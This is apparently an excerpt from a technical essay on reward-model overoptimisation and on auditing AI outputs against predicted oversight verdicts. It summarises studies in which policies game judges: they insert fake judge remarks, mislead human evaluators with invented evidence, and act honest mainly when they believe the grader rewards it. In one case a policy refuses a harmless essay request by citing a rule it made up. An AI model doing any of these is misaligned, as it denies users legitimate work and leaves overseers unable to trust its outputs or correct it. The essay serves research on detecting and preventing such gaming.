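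A low error on past outputs gives some protection if the policy stays close to where it started. If training makes no output more than $C$ times as common as before, the average error grows by at most a factor of $C$. In this example $C$ is 10,000, so the error can grow from 0.0001 to 1, and the bound gives no protection.

Researchers usually measure how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

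$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the original is 0 when training has not changed the policy. If the trained policy produces only outputs that together made up 1 in 10,000 of the original's outputs, the KL divergence is at least $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. Many developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence.

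### The real score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes with this distance. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices.

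The researchers then pushed up the predicted scores in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the predictor picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself does not change. The other way was reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the average gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

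Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly real quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the predictor's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25 and returns to zero at $d = 5$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ selection is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so that peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

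Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation with the two methods.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training and peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the best score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

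The decline tells us something about the predictor's errors. If the predicted score were the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, and $X$ were also normal, each extra point of predicted score would bring on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of real improvement. With equal variances that is half a point. Real quality would then rise more slowly than predicted but would never fall. Since it did fall, the errors cannot all have been noise of this simple kind.

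*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on human choices, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

### How much does more data help?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible output is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the outputs suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in real quality is at most

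$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy can at best pick the best of those, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the average. Moving the policy further than the data supports brings no further real improvement and risks exploiting the predictor's errors. By this rule, ten times as much data justifies raising the limit on KL divergence by only about 2.3.

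In the model, comparing two outputs reveals nothing about a third, whereas a real reward model generalises. So Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and predictors trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest predictor, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Returns diminish quickly under either form, since a 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. The researchers selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they have not shown that the rule holds when a policy trains on the scores.

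### Equally accurate judges, opposite results

Two predictors can be equally accurate on past cases but not equally safe to train against, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then used these judges to reward policies.

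Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Of those that reasoned, some had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and others only from its scores. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Trained judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's final score for the policies |
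|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gold reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gold reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The policies eventually earned close to the highest possible scores from the judges that trained them. The gold judge's scores for these policies depended on which judge had supplied the reward, but that judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict them. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than one point and led to opposite results. A larger judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more closely than either, yet it still produced policies that the gold judge scored poorly, and a KL penalty did not prevent this. The two software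 reward models had already shown a similar pattern, since they selected patches equally well but behaved differently in training.

Even the high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one high-scoring policy and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text, inserted a line marking the end of the response, and added a note praising the refusal. It then made up a rule that banned exactly this request. It used this strategy consistently in over 100 answers that the researchers checked. The gold judge kept giving such answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. On a different benchmark, GPT-4.1 judged this policy's creative writing better than Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

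A predictor that better reproduces the gold judge's reasoning may also reproduce its weaknesses, and a policy trained against the predictor can exploit those weaknesses in both the predictor and the judge. Reading a few of the policy's answers revealed this problem, which checking the policy with the gold judge would have missed.

### Misleading human evaluators

Models trained this way can mislead people too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

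| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

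Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were barely more correct. After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the common errors people look for. Some of its programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The programming reward was a good predictor by the usual standard. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a human verdict, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts. A policy that learns to fool such a predictor can therefore also learn to fool the evaluators, even if they never judge its output during training.

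The evaluators had little time and were often wrong even before training. A reviewer who spends days on a patch would presumably catch more, but every review leaves some things unchecked, and training on predicted verdicts favours faults in what goes unchecked. The effect also occurs without human evaluators. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that when a language model trains on its own judgments without a reference answer, its outputs become more convincing but no more correct.

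### Training with a critic

Developers could train an opponent to point out what a judge overlooks, which a policy might otherwise exploit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their policy, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on verdicts from a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge had instructions but was not trained on verdicts, so the results may not carry over to a trained predictor.

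In the baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge assesses it eight times. The reward $r$ is the share of those verdicts that accept the solution. In the debate version, the same model also acts as a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short critique for the judge. The critic's reward is $1 - r$. If six of the eight verdicts accept the solution, the reward is 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the policy for matching them.

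To see whether the policy was exploiting the judge, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between verdicts and correct answers:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{b - ac}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,c(1-c)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of solutions that the judge accepts, $c$ is the share that are correct, and $b$ is the share that are both accepted and correct. The MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for random ones. In the original set of 1,000 patches, rejecting every untidy patch gives an MCC of 0.33.

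Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the MCC steadily fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy learned to insert remarks posing as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the extra two points, because developers without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

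These figures come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run on correct answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, which they acknowledge is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge, but it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

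Simpler remedies did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it sooner. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and worsened the later decline. In preliminary tests, using a critic that was not trained alongside the policy was no better than using none.

Exploiting a judge also seems to generalise more easily than solving problems. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much larger for the policy trained on correct answers than for the policies trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn to fool the judge everywhere even if the judge is easy to fool on only a small share of training cases.

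### Critics can exploit the judge as well

The critic was told to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered, but it earned a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. Over training, it came to follow the reward rather than the instructions. It often conceded that a solution was correct early on, but rarely did by the end. Instead, it pointed out steps that the solution had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem.

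In early experiments with no limit on length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, although a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will normally learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

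The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic now bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. The MCC held up best when the policy could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone and worst with no critique. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched what the stronger judge achieved with only a critique. Replies had made no measurable difference with the stronger judge or in the earlier debate experiments without training, so their value may depend on having a weak judge and a critic that has learned to bluff.

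In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic based on the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a less favourable concurrent experiment, which used an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on easier mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate, but exploitation of the judge got worse because the critic learned to raise spurious objections that the weaker judge accepted. Accuracy can improve despite this because training still favours correct solutions as long as the judge rejects them less often than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve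 most of the problems before training, which they think is why its trainers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiment, both the solver and the critic had more to learn.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a GPT-4-Turbo judge on verdicts, then used it to reward a smaller model as it learned to debate against copies of itself. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When the model trained as a consultant with no opponent, it became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The researchers assigned the answers that the debaters defended, so the experiment shows that their arguments became more useful, but it doesn't show that a policy would choose better answers.

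### Policies that learn what the grader rewards

Training may also change what a policy pursues. A policy that pursues what developers want and one that pursues what the grader rewards behave differently only when those goals conflict, just as a direct translator and a human simulator give different answers only when the evaluator is wrong.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by changing what models believed. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while company leaders demand honesty. In another's, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished. If the copies' behaviour differs in line with what each grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking, meaning that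 its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
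|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version would have looked very honest to developers whose grader rewarded honesty, but that behaviour depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more strongly when it conflicted with that of users, company leaders or the law. Their choices changed much less when the other parties conflicted with each other. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tasks and mixed on others. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the invented documents better, and found none that fully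 accounted for the results.

Training models to cheat on tests also made them more reward-seeking. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for another open model, Kimi K2.5.

A developer who uses predicted verdicts as the reward also faces a risk that better prediction alone may not remove. The policy may satisfy an accurate predictor throughout training but behave differently once it believes that nobody is grading it or that the grader rewards different behavior.

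### Does raising the predicted verdict raise the real one?

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial cannot wait for the outcome that matters, such as stroke, and they may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, instead. A drug might lower blood pressure without preventing strokes, even though people with lower blood pressure have fewer of them. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion stricter than correlation: once the surrogate's value is known, knowing whether the patient received the treatment should add no information about the outcome.

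For a predictor of oversight verdicts, the predicted verdict $q$ is the surrogate, the real verdict $V$ is the outcome and training against the predictor is the treatment. The criterion then requires that

$$P(V = 1 \mid q, \text{after training}) = P(V = 1 \mid q, \text{before training})$$

The patch predictor fails once the system is trained to score well with it. Before training, 98% of the patches that score 0.98 pass the full inquiry, but after training only 90% do. Developers can check for this failure by running the full process on outputs from before and after training, then comparing the pass rates of outputs with the same predicted score.

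A predictor that fails this test may still be useful as a reward if training on it raises the real pass rate by less than predicted. But the curves of Gao and colleagues show that such gains can stop later in training, and Liu and colleagues found that one judge can produce them while another of nearly equal accuracy does not. Developers therefore have to repeat the comparison as training continues, which also gives them fresh verdicts for retraining the predictor. If the policy may have learned to mislead the full process, they also need evidence from outside that process, such as hidden tests or a record of whether the shop's customers received the right refunds.

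## How often should the full process still be run, and on which cases?

Developers need real verdicts on outputs from both before and after training to compare pass rates, so they have to keep running the full process on some cases even when a predictor supplies all the rewards. Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this called a human in the counterfactual loop. The system always acts on the predicted verdict, and a small random share of cases also gets a real verdict.

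### Acting on predictions and checking a few at random

For each case, the system predicts the verdict and acts on it. Each case then has a small random chance, 1 in 100,000 in Christiano's example, of being examined by a person, who gives a verdict. Because the system has already acted, the examination can take days and involve a whole group of people. When something goes wrong, either the predictor misjudged what the process would have concluded, or the process would have made the same mistake.

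Some cases must still go through the full process, because the predictor estimates what the verdict would be if the coin came up heads. If it never did, there would be no real verdicts to train the predictor on or check its estimates against. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes two common problems that fresh verdicts address. The cases may change over time, and the old training data may contain coincidental patterns that no longer hold, like the link between tidy code and careful testing in the patch example. Reviewers also need to stay in practice, although a few cases a day should be enough for that.

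The draw must also be unpredictable. The predictor learns from the audited cases and is used on all of them, which works only if an audited case is as likely to pass as any other case that looks the same:

$$P(V = 1 \mid x, \text{audited}) = P(V = 1 \mid x)$$

This would fail if the reviewer examined only patches that customers had complained about, because those patches are faulty more often than others that look the same. It would also fail if the policy could detect an audit and take more care during it. The late version of o3 shows that this is a realistic worry, since it kept its promises mainly when it predicted that the grader would reward honesty.

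Christiano's remedy is to draw the cases for the full process only after the system has acted. If the system cannot predict the draw, the cases it learns from cannot differ noticeably from the rest. He doubts that researchers will ever need cryptographic random numbers for this, but he thinks it useful to know that such a robust version exists.

The real verdict comes too late to stop the action, so the arrangement suits decisions where developers can tolerate an occasional mistake. They can usually tolerate a bad reward for one training example, but not a patch that could wipe the shop's records.

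### How many audits are enough?

Suppose developers audit $n$ randomly chosen outputs that the predictor accepted, and find no faults. If the true fault rate among accepted outputs were $f$, the chance of this would be $(1-f)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 audits find no faults, developers can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. One fault among the 300 would raise that limit to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, developers would need about 3,000 audits without a fault.

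These limits depend on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of outputs. Three hundred audits give nearly the same limits for ten million patches as for 100,000. At one audit per 100,000 decisions, though, collecting 300 audits would take 30 million decisions. Developers should therefore choose the number of audits they need and use it to calculate the share of decisions to audit.

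The calculation also assumes that the full process catches every fault. If it catches only 85%, 300 clean audits put the true rate below about 1.2%. Random audits are likely to miss rare disasters. If one patch in 10,000 deletes the refund calculation, 300 audits have a 3% chance of including such a patch.

The policy keeps changing during training, so audits of last week's outputs may not apply to the current policy. Developers who can run 400 audits could run them all at the end or audit 40 outputs at each of ten points along the way. With a pass rate of 90%, 40 audits give a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, which is too large to detect a small decline. But if the policy started deleting the refund calculation in every patch, the next 40 audits would all fail, and the developers could stop the run.

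### Combining audits with predictions

Averaging the predictor's scores over all outputs gives a precise estimate of the pass rate, but it may be wrong. The audits alone give an unbiased estimate, but an imprecise one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. With predictions for $N$ outputs and audits of $n$ others, the estimated pass rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(V_j - q(x_j)\big)$$

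The first part is the average prediction. The second is the average of the real verdict minus the prediction across the audited cases, and it cancels the predictor's bias.

After training, every patch in the earlier example looks clean and scores 0.98, although only 90% are good. If 400 audits find 40 faulty patches, the average difference between verdict and score is $0.90 - 0.98 = -0.08$, and the corrected estimate is 0.90. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/400} = 0.015$, so the pass rate probably lies between 87% and 93%. Far fewer audits would have been enough to show that the scores were inflated. If 98% of patches really passed, 100 audits would find ten or more faults less than one time in 10,000.

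But the predictions have not made the estimate more precise. The audits alone would also have given 0.90 with a standard error of 0.015, because a predictor that gives every patch the same score provides no information about which patches fail.

A predictor reduces the number of audits needed only if its scores correlate with the verdicts. When there are many more predictions than audits, the squared standard error is the variance of $V - q$ divided by $n$, where $V$ is the verdict, $q$ is the predictor's score, and $n$ is the number of audits. The table shows how many audits give a standard error of 0.015.

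| Predictor | Variance of $V - q$ | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every patch | 0.09 | 400 |
| Clean or untidy, before training | 0.0804 | 357 |
| A much better predictor | 0.03 | 133 |

The predictor that could tell clean patches from untidy ones saves about 11% of the audits, and the better one saves two thirds.

A bad predictor can increase the number of audits needed. Suppose it accepts half of all patches at random. The variance of $V - q$ is then $0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34$, and developers would need nearly four times as many audits as they would without the predictor. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying every prediction in the formula by a weight $\lambda$, which it estimates from the data. If the predictions are useless, the weight falls to about zero, and the estimate depends on the audits alone.

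The standard error formula fails when audits find no faults. If all 300 audited patches pass and have the same score, the differences do not vary and the calculated error is zero. Developers should then use the limit of $3/n$ instead.

The same method can measure whether training has improved a policy. Developers give the old and new versions the same tasks and audit both answers to some of them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of audits saved is about the squared correlation between the real difference in the two answers' scores and the predicted difference. A correlation of 0.5 would save a quarter of the audits. The paper tests the method on six datasets of machine translations. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can save audits, since the human scores reveal that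 its preferences tend to be reversed.

### Why a judge rarely replaces more than half the audits

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings for accept-or-reject verdicts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the real ones, no unbiased method can make each audit worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

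audits without the judge, however many cheap verdicts it uses. They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge is wrong at least as often as the system it evaluates, provided it is right at least half the time. In that case, the judge can at best double the value of each audit.

The accuracy that developers usually report for a judge is a poor guide to how many audits it can replace. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches are faulty. One judge accepts every patch, and another rejects all 100 faulty patches but also 100 good ones. Both are right 900 times. The first saves no audits, while the second's verdicts have a squared correlation of 0.44 with the real ones, so each audit gives as much information as 1.8 audits would without the judge. A third judge ignores the patches and accepts 90% of them at random. It matches the average pass rate and agrees with the real verdicts 82% of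 the time, but it also saves no audits.

Dorner and colleagues tested model judges on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. The judges cut the number of real labels needed by more than half only when strong models evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the reduction was still less than half when the evaluated model was better than the judge.

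These judges were general language models, and a predictor trained on many verdicts could do better. If the predictor makes only a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the evaluated system, the limit rises to $2/\epsilon$. For example, if the system has a 10% fault rate and the predictor is wrong 2.5% of the time, $\epsilon$ is 0.25, and each audit could be as informative as up to eight audits without the predictor. Dorner and colleagues expect such gains where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where plenty of data is available to train a specialised evaluator.

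Developers can also reduce the number of audits they need by choosing how many to run on each kind of patch. Before training, the verdicts on untidy patches varied much more than those on clean ones. If developers choose patches at random within each group but take two thirds of them from the untidy group, they need 277 audits for a standard error of 0.015, compared with the 357 given above. They must then weight each group's result by its share of all patches. This method also stops working once the policy makes every patch look clean.

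### Can rare audits deter faults?

Audits can also change a policy's behaviour. William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed setting the penalty for a forbidden action in inverse proportion to the chance of detecting it. He quotes Jeremy Bentham's 1789 principle that a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". In his main example, an AI system writes an essay using a library too large for its overseer to search for plagiarised passages. The overseer checks the essay against a few random books and imposes a very large penalty for any copying it finds.

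Suppose a fault gains the policy a reward of 1, and audits catch it with probability $d$. With a penalty of $P$, the fault is worth on average

$$1 - dP$$

If developers audit 2.5% of patches and the process catches 80% of the faults in those patches, $d$ is 2%, so the penalty must exceed 50 to make the fault unprofitable.

The argument assumes that the policy responds to its true expected reward, but in reinforcement learning a policy mostly adjusts to rewards it has actually received. Suppose the penalty is 100, so that a fault loses 1 on average. About 49 in every 50 faulty patches still gain 1, and the rewards vary so much that the average over 200 faulty patches is still uncertain by about 1. If only one patch in 10,000 has the fault, a penalty arrives about once in 500,000 patches. The policy may learn to produce the fault long before the penalties outweigh the gains. Training algorithms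 that cap extreme rewards to keep learning stable would weaken the deterrent further.

A policy that reasons about its rewards might respond to the penalty sooner, but it could also look for the faults that audits are least likely to catch. If audits catch another fault only 0.1% of the time, a penalty of 50 lowers the policy's expected reward from that fault by only 0.05, and the policy still gains by committing it. Developers therefore need a lower bound on the chance of detection that holds for every fault they want to deter.

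Setting the penalty very high to be safe can leave the policy better off refusing to write patches at all. Suppose it makes honest mistakes in 10% of its patches, and audits catch 2% of those mistakes. A penalty of 500 then reduces its reward by an average of 1 per patch, which might be as much as a good patch earns. Saunders makes a similar point about the essay writer, which might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare because it could accidentally copy one of the many books about Shakespeare.

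### Sending uncertain cases to the full process

Random audits leave most individual faults in place. If developers audit 2% of patches, nobody examines about 98% of the faulty ones. Escalation is meant to catch more of them by sending a case to the full process when something suggests the prediction may be wrong.

Developers can run the full process when the predictor's confidence is low, but they need to know how much confidence is enough to skip it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a procedure for choosing this threshold for a judge that picks the better of two answers.

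1. They collect human verdicts on a few hundred cases and have the judge give a verdict and a confidence level for each.
2. They start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on cases above it.
3. From that count, they calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, using the same kind of calculation as for the 300 audits.
4. They lower the threshold step by step for as long as the limit stays below the rate they are willing to accept.

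Suppose a team accepts a disagreement rate of up to 10% and wants 90% confidence that the true rate is no higher. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 cases above the threshold, the upper limit on the true rate is about 9%, and the team can try a lower threshold. If it disagrees on 17, the observed rate is 8.5% but the upper limit is about 12%, so the team keeps the previous threshold.

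One method measures a judge model's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the probabilities it gives. The method also arranges judges in a cascade, where a cheap model goes first and a case moves to a more expensive one only if the cheap model's confidence is too low. If no model's confidence is high enough, the case gets no automatic verdict.

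The experiment was repeated 1,000 times with different random splits of the data. The table compares the cascade with using GPT-4 alone and taking its stated probability at face value.

| Cases and target agreement with people | Method | Cases that received a verdict | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% | Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
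| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4 at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Calibrated cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade met its target about 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but it gave no verdict on between a third and a half of the cases. GPT-4's own probabilities were far too high to use as a threshold.

The cases without a verdict were also harder for people. On a sample of chatbot answers, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the rest. Low confidence can therefore mean that reviewers would disagree among themselves, in which case one more verdict would do little to resolve the question. In the refund review, it can also mean that the predictor lacks a fact that an inquiry would find, which makes escalation worthwhile, but a confidence score does not distinguish between these two situations.

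The guarantee applies to the average over all cases above the threshold, and it holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting the threshold on some chatbots' outputs and applying it to the outputs of others, and the cascade still met its targets in over 90% of runs. But none of these chatbots had been trained against the judge. The procedure also requires errors to become rarer as confidence rises. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out that this may not hold in practice, and they train a separate model to estimate confidence.

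### Disagreement and learned stopping

Developers can also train several predictors and escalate when they disagree. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* covers the case where at least one predictor is good, the others may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody knows which is which. For each new question, the system compares the answers of the predictors that have done well so far. If they agree, it uses their answer. If they differ significantly, it asks a person, uses the person's answer and updates every predictor's record.

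The good predictor should always be among those with a good record, so when those predictors all agree, their answer matches the good predictor's. A bad predictor's record worsens each time its disagreement triggers a question and it turns out to be wrong. It also cannot make the system ask a person something strange and harmful, because the system only asks questions that come up in its normal work. The author hoped to prove that the number of questions need not grow much faster than the number of predictors.

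The scheme depends on having one good predictor, and there may be none when the verdict depends on outside evidence. If nobody tells the predictors that some old orders have no currency, they may all accept a patch that crashes on those orders. Predictors are more likely to disagree about derivable evidence, because some may work it out and others miss it. Even then, agreement is weak evidence when models tend to make the same mistakes, as when stronger judges repeated Jev's errors.

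A judge can also learn when to investigate. The reward for VeriCUA's judge taught it to inspect the computer only when the screenshots left its verdict uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that its inspections used about half as many tokens as those requested by a prompted GPT-5.4. Most of the gain from inspecting came from the first of two allowed rounds, so even limited escalation can provide much of the benefit.

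### Why confident errors need random audits

When VeriCUA's judge supplied rewards to another agent, it was wrong far more often than it tried to inspect the computer, so in at least 14% of cases it gave a wrong verdict without trying to inspect. No rule based on the judge's own doubts would have caught those errors. *SCOPE*, another method for deciding when to trust an AI judge, also starts from the problem that such judges often report high confidence when they are wrong.

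Reviewing only the cases that a predictor scores poorly is riskier when a policy is trained against that predictor. If developers escalate only patches that score below 0.8, they will review none once the policy has learned to make every patch look clean to the predictor. If one patch in ten were faulty, reviewing 400 randomly chosen patches instead would let them find about 40 faults and learn that the scores were too high.

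Developers who use both methods must keep the results separate. Suppose that before training they review all 400 untidy patches and a random 30 of the 600 clean ones. They can expect to find 88 faults in the first group and about 0.6 in the second. Pooling the reviewed patches gives a fault rate of 21%, twice the true rate. Weighting each group's fault rate by the group's full size gives the correct 10%.

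Leaving out the escalated cases creates the opposite error, because the remaining patches have a fault rate of only 2%. Dorner and colleagues raise a similar objection to judges that abstain when unsure. If a judge abstains more often on one system's outputs than on another's, comparing the systems on the remaining cases can favour the wrong one.

### Two checks on the predictor itself

Audits also help developers find out why a predictor is wrong. As a first check, developers run the full process twice on some audited cases, with reviewers who do not see each other's conclusions, and use the rate of disagreement to measure the noise in the verdicts.

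Suppose two reviewers disagree on 12 of 200 patches, so that noise adds about 0.03 to the predictor's squared error against a single review. If that error is 0.08, a better model or more information might reduce the remaining 0.05 or so. If it is 0.035, the predictor is already close to the best possible score, and further work would improve it little. With only 200 double reviews, the noise estimate could be off by more than half, so a small gap between it and the predictor's error is weak evidence of whether the predictor can be improved.

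When the process is a language model, it can easily be run a second time. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when allowed some randomness in its answers. But two runs of one model share its biases, so comparing them measures only how consistent the process is, not whether its verdicts are right.

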